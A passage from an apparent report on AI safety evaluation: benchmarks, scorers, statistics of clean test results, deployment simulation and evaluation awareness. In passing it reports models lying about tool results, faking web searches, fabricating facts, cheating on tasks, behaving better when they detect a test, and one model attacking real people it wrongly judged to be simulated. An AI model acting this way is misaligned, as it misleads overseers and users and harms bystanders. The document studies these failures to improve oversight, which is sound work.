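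Most developers do less than this. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. They classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative rather than exact.

### Collecting the prompts

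A benchmark can only find failures that its prompts might provoke. In the same review, 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81 per cent) tested only for predefined risks. Another 33 tested for new forms of a familiar failure, for example by using software to mutate prompts, and just two tested for failures that nobody had foreseen. It is sensible to start with known risks, but passing such a test is little evidence that a model is safe from other risks.

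Many harms also develop over a conversation, but 143 of the benchmarks used single exchanges. MLCommons limited the first version of its benchmark to one prompt and one response, and excluded hazards that need a longer context. OpenAI describes signs of risk spread across messages or hidden in otherwise ordinary conversations. A user might mention a loss, later mention trouble sleeping, and then ask a factual question about medicines. A tester who sends only the last message will miss the reason for concern.

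The test prompts are often unlike what people type. *AIR-Bench 2024* describes how its developers expanded a bare request to assess a loan, written for a category on creditworthiness, into a scene with a named applicant, a $50,000 loan and a credit score of 720. The added detail makes the prompt more realistic, but the developers also wrote every prompt so that a human reader could clearly see the risky intention, and real users don't always make theirs clear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those to compare them with.

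Prompts also become less useful as tests once a developer publishes them, because they can end up in the training data of later models. One developer, who estimates an expiry date for each dataset, told Li and colleagues that a prompt stays valid only until someone shares it. Tests also become less useful as models improve and almost all of them pass. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run from Stanford, includes four sets of harmful requests, and Stewart and colleagues found that models passed 92 to 94 per cent of items on three of them. Results on those three sets no longer distinguish the models, and models that pass on familiar wording may still fail under attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned good ratings on the MLCommons benchmark in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers used jailbreaks, prompts written to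 get round a model's refusals.

### Scoring the answers

Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79 per cent) used pass or fail rates as their main or only measure. Someone has to decide what counts as a failure, and that decision can matter more than the choice of prompts.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from providers' usage policies. Each benchmark has its own scorer, a language model with written instructions for judging answers. They collected answers from 13 open models and gave the same answers to all five scorers. For the prompts of a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions, the scorers produced these results:

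| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Share of answers it marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer without a refusal | 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial compliance in breach of policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

A provider could report almost any of these figures for the same models. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, but this held for only 8 of the 13 models individually. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places in the rankings. One model adapted for finance ranged over nine places, so a single benchmark could mislead a deployer choosing between middling models. The benchmarks' agreement on rankings also depended on the harm, with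 an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy.

### Attack success and harm

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Its usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a scorer judges successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, point out that "success" can mean either that the model did what the attacker asked or that its output could hurt someone. In their example, a model told to write fake news produces a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A scorer that searches for refusal phrases counts this as a success, though the headline is unlikely to harm anybody.

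Harm can also occur without an attack. In the pharmacy case, the father asked an ordinary question and the chatbot told him ten times the right dose. A red team could report an attack success rate of zero for that chatbot and still miss the error.

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported attack success rates, while only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then applied eight automatic scorers to the same outputs from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. For one type of attack, a team member also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found similar rates of harmful answers for the two models, 4.2 and 5.0 per cent. The automatic rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. Llama-2 looked more vulnerable under one scorer, and Llama-3 did under OpenAI's moderation tool. That tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the human labeller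 considered harmless, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the cutoff. When a scorer rated answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, and counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent. The hand labels reflect one person's judgement, but the scorers' disagreement with one another does not depend on those labels.

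Treating every refusal as safe causes a different error. *AIR-Bench 2024* uses a language model as a judge, which gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for detailed help, even with a warning. The judge agreed well with human raters, so it probably applies the rule as written. One of the benchmark's categories is advice in regulated fields such as medicine. If a tester put the father's question in that category, a refusal would score 1, while the correct dose and the tenfold overdose would both score 0.

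### Grading severity

A pass-or-fail rate gives an insult the same weight as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way, for example by drawing on earlier research or an industry standard. For the other 22, developers relied on their own judgement, let a language model assign the levels, or gave no reason.

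A total score depends on how many mild failures equal one severe failure, which labels such as "mild" and "severe" don't specify. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. They took four severity levels from an existing assessment scale and, with experts' help, gave them weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose Model A fails ten times at the level weighted 0.1, and Model B fails once at the level weighted 1. Model A has ten times as many failures, but both models score 1. If the weights had been 0, 1, 2 and 3, A would have scored 10 and B 3.

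Severity can also depend on who is asking. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high-risk questions about suicide, new study finds* describes work by researchers from RAND, Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, who prepared 30 questions on suicide. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, 13 clinicians rated each question by the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. These ratings don't consider the person asking. In MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, psychiatric experts instead judged responses in light of how much suicidal thinking the user's prompt revealed. Their method suits a chatbot better, since the same fact about a medicine may be useful to a nursing student and dangerous to someone in crisis.

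### One score for several behaviours

Averaging the scores also creates a validity problem. HELM Safety gives each model a single score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, which readers could easily mistake for a measure of how reliably the model refuses. Stewart and colleagues tested that reading on 81 models and 398 requests. If one tendency to refuse explained all the results, a single number for each model, combined with the properties of each request, should predict whether the model passes on that request.

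Using three numbers per model reduced the prediction error on held-out results to 0.258, from 0.322 for the best single-number version. The three numbers represented direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright requests differed most from the others, probably because reciting a text depends on whether the model memorised it. A provider could therefore raise its HarmBench score by stopping its model from reciting books, without making its answers about weapons any safer.

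### Weighting failures by real use

Refusal rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

*calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence*

The part in brackets is the share of risky test prompts that the model does not refuse. Prevalence is the share of real traffic in that category. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate of how often the model will produce such content in use. They illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, using refusal rates from *AIR-Bench 2024* and prevalences from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of over a million conversations with a free chatbot:

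| Category | Refusal rate | Not refused | Prevalence | Expected per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

For self-harm, 0.022 × 0.0005 is 0.000011, or 11 in a million. The model failed about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, but the expected frequency is about a thousand times higher because people asked for sexual content far more often. These figures follow the appendix of Yu and colleagues' paper because the paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content.

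These numbers are unreliable. The prevalences come from an automatic filter, and *WildChat* warns that an anonymous chatbot may attract people who want to discuss things they would avoid elsewhere. The formula also combines rates measured on different kinds of messages. The refusal rate comes from prompts written to be risky, whereas the filter may flag a novelist's love scene or a plea for help, which it could be wrong to refuse. The numbers also leave out severity, and eleven bad answers about self-harm may do more damage than 11,500 erotic stories.

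The teenage mental-health benchmark shows the same effect with newer models. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below an acceptable standard in 12.5 per cent of cases. Yu and colleagues still estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they put OpenAI's platform at 59 per cent of use and Anthropic's at 3 per cent. They had to assume how often teenagers have such conversations, so this is an estimate of exposure, not a count of injuries.

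They also estimated what copyright failures might cost a platform with a thousand daily users. They multiplied a 0.6 per cent failure rate by the share of relevant attacks (about 1 per cent), the chance of legal action (0.2 per cent), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. They had no figure for how many attacks concern copyright, so they used the share of all jailbreaks instead. The typical award also understates the average, since a few awards run to millions.

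### What zero failures prove

Suppose a provider tries 520 harmful prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench collection, and gets no harmful answers. Kaur calculates how much that result should change anyone's mind.

Let *p* be the harm rate, the chance that a prompt of this kind produces a harmful answer. The chance that one prompt produces no harm is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now compare a worrying rate, *p*ᵤ, with an acceptable one, *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the worrying rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate:

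*likelihood ratio = (1 − p*ᵤ*)ⁿ ÷ (1 − p*ₛ*)ⁿ = [(1 − p*ᵤ*) ÷ (1 − p*ₛ*)]ⁿ*

The updated odds that the model has the worrying rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

If a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is worrying and 0.05 per cent is acceptable, a model with the worrying rate would pass all 520 prompts 59 per cent of the time, and a model with the acceptable rate would do so 77 per cent of the time. Passing every prompt is therefore 0.77 times as likely at the worrying rate as at the acceptable one. This is almost no evidence against the worrying rate, since someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should lower its probability only from 50 to 44 per cent.

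Commoner harms are much easier to test for. With rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds. The table shows how many prompts a clean result needs when the acceptable rate is half the worrying one:

| Worrying rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
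| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The strength of the evidence also depends on how far apart the two rates are. The same 520 clean prompts barely help distinguish a rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent, but they cut the odds of a 1 per cent rate, relative to 0.05 per cent, by a factor of about 140. Anyone who reports a clean result should therefore state which rate they want to rule out.

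A provider that does not want to choose two rates can report an upper limit on the harm rate. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the rate at which a test would find no failures only one time in twenty. For large *n* this is close to 3 ÷ *n* (the rule of three). With no failures in 520 trials, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. A model at that limit would produce about 5,700 harmful answers per million such prompts.

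The upper limit of 0.57 per cent on the true failure rate holds only if the scorer catches every failure. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, one classifier missed 21 of the 48 answers that the human labeller considered harmful. If a scorer caught the same share of failures in the 520-prompt test, the upper limit would rise to about 1 per cent.

A failure can be weaker evidence about how often a model fails than a clean result. One harmful answer in 520 trials multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1 per cent, rather than 0.05 per cent, by only 1.54. If the choice is between 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the same result favours the lower rate, because a tester would expect about five harmful answers at 1 per cent. But a harmful answer that testers can reproduce does prove that the model is capable of giving it, whereas no number of clean trials can prove that it isn't.

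### When trials are not independent

The formula treats every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But developers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse its near-copies. Statisticians correct for this roughly by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten prompts per template and a *ρ* of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones.

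Repeating a question has the same effect. In the suicide study that PsyPost describes, researchers asked three chatbots 30 questions, 100 times each, and collected 9,000 answers. If *ρ* were 0.5, the 3,000 answers from each chatbot would carry about as much information as 59 independent ones. The repetitions show how consistently a chatbot handles those 30 questions, but they provide very little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

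Independence also doesn't make the prompts representative. A clean result puts an upper limit on the harm rate for prompts like those in the test, but Kaur shows that it puts no limit on the rate in real use unless something links the two. Replaying real conversations is one way to link them.

### Rare and catastrophic harms

For some harms, such as help with a biological weapon, even one success in a million attempts might be too many. Suppose a provider can afford to test 100,000 independent prompts, and none produces the harm. Kaur calculates that if the unacceptable harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half as high, this result would not halve the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate rather than the acceptable one. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is that rare, because nobody has reliable figures. But where a danger might be that rare,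 the provider needs evidence other than a larger benchmark.

One option is a test that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones more sharply. Suppose a team of experts succeeds in 90 per cent of its campaigns against a dangerous model and 10 per cent against an acceptable one. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a rate of 0.1 per cent. If the team also succeeded in 85 per cent of its campaigns against acceptable models, one failure would give a ratio of only 0.67, so a high attack success rate is not enough to make a test informative.

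These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and a provider would have to measure its own. It can estimate the team's success rate by having the team test a model known to have the dangerous ability, though Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this rate. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it involves hundreds of prompts, because the experts adapt each prompt to the earlier answers. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, a failed campaign is weaker evidence than the formula implies. Providers could also test whether people accomplish more of a dangerous task with the model than without it, but nobody has yet worked out how to weigh those results in the same terms.

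### What benchmark developers expected

The developers Li and colleagues interviewed hoped people would use safety benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account. Most did not know whether anyone used theirs in these ways. One had published a benchmark on a popular sharing site and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other companies had adopted it.

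Those working in industry did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own deployed systems. They relied on constantly changing internal tests that draw on red teaming, user logs and feedback. One developer suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for public relations, and another worried that good scores create a false sense of safety. Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. The others had no plans to, citing the cost, a lack of new data or no sign that people were using their benchmarks.

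The study covered five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common these experiences are. If they are typical, outsiders can inspect the public benchmarks, which may be outdated, but not the internal tests on which companies base their decisions. Li and colleagues want companies to describe their internal methods publicly, and suggest that a standards body such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect feedback on which benchmarks people use.

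## Predicting how often a model will misbehave after release

A benchmark shows how a model handles selected prompts. Before releasing a model, a provider also needs to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI researchers have tried to forecast this by using the new model to replay old conversations, a method they call deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among the company's current methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

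### Replaying real conversations

Suppose OpenAI plans to replace a model in ChatGPT with a newer one. The simulation runs as follows:

1. Software picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes what came after. If a father described his daughter's fever, got an answer and then asked how much painkiller syrup to give her, the sample might end at his question about the syrup.
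2. The new model receives that text and writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. The researchers write instructions by which a separate model, the grader, will recognise each kind of misbehaviour, and then freeze them. The share of new replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders judge a sample of its real replies, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

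If the grader flags 16 of 100,000 replayed replies for helping someone commit violence, the forecast is 16 per 100,000. This figure doesn't need to be weighted by real use, as Yu and colleagues' benchmark results were, because a random sample of conversations already contains each kind of request about as often as users make it.

The graders have to stay unchanged after release. Otherwise, the provider could rewrite them to make the observed rate of misbehavior match its forecast.

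### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven categories cover harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine cover conduct such as misreporting what a tool returned. They forecast rates for the three later models, retrospectively in the case of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

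They compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only some of the harmful-content categories. In those categories, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54 per cent). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of such changes.

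The comparison covers only 13 cases, and three of the older method's six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the older method predicted no direction of change, which counted as a miss. Without those three cases, the newer method is right in 9 of 10 and the older one in 7. When smaller changes are included, the newer method is right in 20 of 27 cases and the older one in 16.

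The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later measured. For GPT-5.4 they varied a good deal in quality. The first three columns of figures below are flagged replies per 100,000:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Observed minus forecast, per billion replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | about 0 |
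| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 86,000 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | −18,000 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 215,000 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 1,951,000 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 335,000 |

The simulation was best at predicting lying about tools, which became three times as common with GPT-5.4. A forecast that assumed the new model would behave like the old one would have missed the increase.

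Overall, though, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the count that OpenAI later observed. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66; researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to claim an improvement). Many rates had barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was hard to improve on. The simulation's forecasts were off by a smaller factor than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine.

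The method is therefore better for predicting that a rate will change than for estimating a stable rate. A provider can't use the simulation for the rates that will change and last month's figures for the rest, because it won't know which rates changed until after release.

### A 21-fold error at a billion replies

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and OpenAI observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. At a billion such replies a day, the provider would expect 17,000 cases and get 352,000. Assuming no change would have given 110,000, also too low but much closer.

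A forecast with a larger error ratio does not always miss more bad replies. The forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, yet at a billion replies a day it would miss almost two million cases. A team estimating how many complaints to expect should look at the difference in counts as well as the ratio. The counts are of replies that a grader flagged, most of which probably injured nobody.

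To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have produced the same rates of misbehavior as real use, but this one did not, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Differences between the old conversations and the new ones mattered less. If the replay had reproduced ChatGPT exactly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed it, but the published forecasts predate the fix.

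Real rates of misbehavior also change while a model is in use. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its instructions to a model after launch. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and concluded that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

### What the replay leaves out

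OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, its employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex and everything sent through its programming interface. The pharmacy's chatbot and the appliance shop's assistant would both use that interface, so the forecasts don't cover them. People may also use Temporary Chats for the conversations they consider most sensitive.

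The graders are also language models. GPT-5 Thinking judged both the replayed replies and the real ones, which makes the two rates comparable but hides any errors it makes on both. If it misses half of all unsafe answers about self-harm both before and after release, the forecast may look excellent even though both rates are half what they should be. The obvious remedy is to have people check a sample of the replies. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they may be imperfect.

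The simulation also stops after one reply. It could show the new model giving the father a wrong dose, but not what happens when he questions the answer and the model defends it. In early experiments, the researchers simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is somewhat reassuring about rates per reply, but less so about harms that build up slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

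This procedure can miss rare misbehaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, the audit of about 700,000 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated that it should have found any that occurred in more than about 2.9 replies per 100,000, provided that it never overlooked a fault appearing at least ten times in the sample. At a billion replies a day, misbehaviour just below that rate could occur more than 28,000 times daily. The only evidence that the audit works comes from a simulated release of GPT-5.1, where it found calculator hacking, a fault OpenAI had not anticipated when it launched that model. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, so OpenAI still uses targeted tests for the rarest dangers.

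Sessions with agents are harder to replay than those with chatbots because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and databases that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the provider is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitator a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent. Both the imitator and the judge were based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might identify more of the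 simulated sessions.

### Forecasting as a form of accountability

When a provider publishes a forecast, others can check whether it was right. If the provider predicts that 11 replies in 100,000 will encourage emotional reliance and the figure turns out to be 32, those holding it to account can ask why. A statement like "We test our models extensively" gives them nothing to check. Williams and colleagues suggest that providers include both the predictions and the later results in their system cards.

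The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on a public research site on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results above come from the April forecasts, which were blind but not made entirely in advance. The March forecasts did not beat the assumption of no change either.

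The team later found that it had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of the correct 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. Because the original entry was public, the team could not quietly replace it, and it reported the correction and its effect.

This is still incomplete accountability by Bovens's definition. OpenAI chose the categories, ran the graders and holds the conversation data, and no outside body can demand an explanation or impose a consequence when a forecast fails. A regulator or auditor using such forecasts would need to know which product and users they cover, how the grader defines each fault, when the provider finalized the figures and when it will report the outcome. The regulator or auditor should also have some say over the categories, since a provider could otherwise publish accurate forecasts of only minor faults.

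### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can run a version of the simulation without a provider's private data if they have a public collection of conversations, access to the new model and a grader. Williams and colleagues tried this by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply in 100,000 *WildChat* conversations.

The estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An outsider could use the estimates to notice that one fault is far more common than another, but should not rely on them to choose between two similar models.

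Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonest conduct. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the typical prediction error for categories of dishonest conduct from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

The *WildChat* conversations are from 2023 and 2024 and used older OpenAI models, so they may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies'. They also contain little of the tool use that is now common. An outsider can make a forecast from them, but only the provider has the model's real conversations with users, which are needed to check it. Public data are most useful for running the same conversations through several companies' models, a comparison that no company can easily make with its private data.

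### When people use something other than the tested model

A forecast for ChatGPT applies to one model in one product. Deployers often add software that changes the model's input, and people may use the model in another language or run a smaller version on their own device.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how added software affects the safety of six leading models, using 60,112 scored tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The average safety score fell by less than one percentage point in each of two common arrangements, one where the model alternates between reasoning and acting and one where several agents work together. A third, map-reduce, splits a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 tests.

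Some individual effects were much larger than the average. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A deployer therefore can't use the average to predict the effect on its own product.

Part of the drop came from the test itself. The map-reduce software often passed multiple-choice questions to the copies without the answer options, so the copies answered a different question. Even with no added software, switching from multiple choice to free text moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests. Gringras attributes this to measurement rather than to any change in the model. The experiment is stronger evidence that a score doesn't carry over to a new setting than it is that map-reduce makes models dangerous.

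Language can make a larger difference. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matched medical questions in English and Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment, which would be dangerous. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for actively harmful.

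Five of the models were small enough to run on a local computer, in compressed versions that store the model's numbers less precisely. Their average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while a leading model accessed over the internet fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. One small model answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili.

The researchers classed 5 per cent of the small models' English answers and 38 per cent of their Hausa answers as harmful. The Hausa figure fell to 25 per cent after they settled a disagreement about whether gibberish in reply to an emergency counts as harm. These percentages are rough because there were only 128 answers in total, but both raters found a wide gap between the small models and the leading one. The researchers can't separate the effect of compression from that of size because they did not test the same model with and without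 compression.

Even the official version of a model may differ from the one its maker tested. Apple lets developers build apps on a language model that runs on the customer's device. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, point out that Apple's published results for tasks such as summarising come from specialised versions that developers can't use. When they tested the general version that developers get, it confidently invented answers to 69 per cent of questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. Three models of similar size did so for 7 to 26 per cent. Apple's model also refused to summarise 18 per cent of harmless texts, while the other three refused none.

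Users had almost no way to recognise the wrong answers, which looked like the right ones and came with the same stated confidence of about 99 per cent. Pandey and colleagues found that developers could detect many of them by asking the model the same question several times and withholding the answer when the replies disagreed. In their test, this cut confident made-up answers from 75 to 3 per cent, but it required more computing and left more questions unanswered.

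Deployers can also run their own replay. When a provider announces a new version, the appliance shop can take last month's conversations, cut each one off after a customer's message, and have the new version write the next reply. The shop would run this through its full assistant, including its instructions, documents and filters, with the payment tool disconnected. If 3,000 representative replies contain no false promise of a refund, the rule of three puts the rate below about one in a thousand, assuming the shop's check would catch every false promise. The shop should include every language its customers write in.

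### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves after release. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

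Conventional tests are easy for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It could recognise the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. For replayed conversations, every measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

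This is a strong argument for replaying real conversations. But GPT-5.2 is now several releases old, and a newer model might be better at detecting small differences between the replay and the real product.

A model may recognise a test and still behave no better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it correctly what the test measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose worsened them.

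*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 per cent, but barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This may still fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the line also hinted at what the test measured. The author describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative.

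Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that awareness of being tested often affects what the model does. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, a judge model linked internal signs of this awareness to a choice Mythos 5.2 made, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount Anthropic's safety results.

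The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 43 per cent, because considering whether a test is under way is weaker than concluding that one is. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

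Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. This is also a problem for deployment simulation, because several of its graders depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. For example, the grader for fabricated facts looks for reasoning in which the model indicates that a statement is untrue before presenting it as true. If newer models write less of this down, the measured rate will fall even if they deceive people just as often.

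Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against dismissing a bad test result on the basis that the model believed nothing in the test was real. They studied an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that can mistake real people for part of a test may make the same mistake after release and harm them.

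## Using test results to decide on release and safeguards

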